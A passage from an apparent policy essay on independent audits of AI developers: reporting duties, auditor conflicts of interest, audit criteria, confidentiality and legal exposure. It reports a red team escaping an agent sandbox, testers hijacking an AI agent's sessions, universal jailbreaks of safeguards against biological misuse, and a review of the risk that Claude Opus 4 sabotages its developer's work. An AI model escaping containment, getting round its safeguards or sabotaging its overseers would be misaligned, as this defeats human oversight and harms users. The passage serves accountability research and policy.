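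The auditor may be the first to notice an event that the developer must report. The developer's 72-hour deadline would then start when the auditor told it, and an audit report takes much longer than that to write. The contract should require the auditor to pass on such findings at once. The Illinois Act doesn't require this, and it doesn't require the auditor to tell the state.

The auditor must also write the opinion that Illinois requires. The isolation held in 11,994 of 12,000 tests, or 99.95%, and nearly all the switch-offs in the sample had proper approval. On those figures, the company has substantially complied with its framework. The escape from the sandbox by the auditor's red team belongs in the assessment of internal controls, but the company may redact that passage to protect its cybersecurity. The public could then read that the company substantially complied without learning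 about the escape.

The auditor is not to blame for this, because the company promised "secure environments" in its framework and the auditor's main task under the law was to check whether it had kept its promises. A legislature could fix much of the problem by requiring a separate opinion on whether the most important controls would work and letting the state read that opinion in full.

### What outside reviewers have examined

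No developer has yet gone through an Illinois audit, but outsiders have reviewed parts of several companies' safeguards. Most of these reviews tested how effective individual controls were.

OpenAI described two outside tests of its controls in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. By combining them with an attack that hijacks the agent, its testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen vulnerability reports. The institute had unusually good access, including to the reasoning of the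 model that monitors conversations.

The same institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting round the safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. The safeguards had nonetheless improved. The testers needed about ten minutes to get round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later. An auditor could reasonably measure how well a filter works by the number of hours an expert needs to defeat it.

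In October 2025, METR published a review of the reasoning in an Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but had reservations about some of the argument. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded companies on public documents and a questionnaire, and gave none of them better than a D for their plans to control much more capable systems. The index is useful for comparing what companies promise, but because it relies on documents, it cannot show whether they keep those promises.

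Much of the outside work in 2026 was on incidents that had already happened. Even then, the company could limit what investigators examined, as OpenAI did when it excluded its own handling of the Hugging Face breach.

None of these reviewers checked a year's decisions to see whether the right person had approved each one in time, as the auditor in the example did with the switch-offs. The public still learns about developers' administrative controls mostly from the developers. The incidents of 2026 suggest this gap is serious, since several began with a missing rule or an alarm that staff misjudged.

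### Agreed criteria

Financial auditors work from accounting rules that many people have argued over for decades, while AI auditors mostly have the developer's own framework. Both Illinois and SB 1047 refer to auditing standards or best practices, but those cover how to conduct an audit, not how well isolated a sandbox must be.

The objection is a good one, but it is weaker for some controls than for others. Auditors can already use NIST's catalogue to check access permissions and logging, and RAND's security levels to check the protection of model weights. Nothing comparable exists for containing agents under test, or for deciding how much of a model's reasoning a monitor should read.

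Waiting for perfect criteria would also delay the experience people need to write them. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits, as Cooley points out, and the standards in that field were also new. In the meantime, auditors can publish the criteria they use. Illinois requires the report to describe the audit's methodology, so readers should be able to tell whether a company passed a strict test or a loose one, unless the company redacts that part.

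### Scarce auditors

Accounting firms know how to test an approval procedure but have little experience with agents that break out of sandboxes. Research organisations such as METR know the models, but few of their staff have auditing experience.

The shortage of qualified auditors is less serious than it sounds, because the Illinois audit applies only to AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue. There are few of them, and a dozen good teams could audit them all. Illinois lets an auditor hire technical experts under contract, so an accounting firm and a group of AI researchers could do the work together.

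A small market has a drawback, however. An auditor with three possible clients can hardly afford to lose one.

### Who pays the auditor

Under both SB 1047 and the Illinois Act, the developer chooses the auditor. The Illinois Act bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but they don't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year.

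It is also unclear whether "financial interest" includes other business between the auditor and the developer. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, and Congress then barred auditors of listed companies from selling them many kinds of consulting. An AI auditor that also sold safety tests to the same developer would have a similar conflict. The Illinois report must disclose the conflicts of the people who worked on the audit, which helps readers judge the report but doesn't remove the conflicts.

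Job prospects also put pressure on auditors, because an AI safety researcher's most likely next employer is one of the companies being audited. An early draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a company for twelve months after auditing it. According to CalMatters' summary, the enacted version only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit. The longer ban might have deterred some of the few qualified people, but without it, an auditor who hopes to join the company afterward has a reason to audit it leniently.

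A legislature could let the state assign auditors from an approved list and charge the developer for the work. An auditor could then no longer win its next contract by writing a mild report. California's two laws will produce a set of criteria and a register, which are most of what such a system needs, but the state has no plan to use them this way.

### Secrets and lawsuits

An auditor who examines a developer's isolation and access permissions will know better than almost anyone how to steal its model. Illinois therefore lets the developer require on-site review and restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". These precautions are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the auditing standards that the same clause requires, because auditors normally have to keep working papers that support their conclusions. Without notes, an auditor could not show in a dispute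 two years later why the isolation controls had passed. The working papers could stay in a locked room at the developer's site, where the auditor would hold a key and the developer would have a duty not to alter them.

The other fear is legal. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and that their findings may be used as evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps communications with lawyers confidential. A company is entitled to legal advice on an audit, but if it sends every worrying finding through its lawyers first, the auditor may see only the findings the company is willing to publish.

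The fear is partly justified, because a developer that gives its auditor full access will probably have more material deviations on record than one that gives as little as it can. Illinois could reduce the penalty for faults that a developer finds and fixes before the audit. It could also make obstructing the auditor a separate violation, so that the developer with the fewest recorded deviations is not automatically the safest from prosecution.
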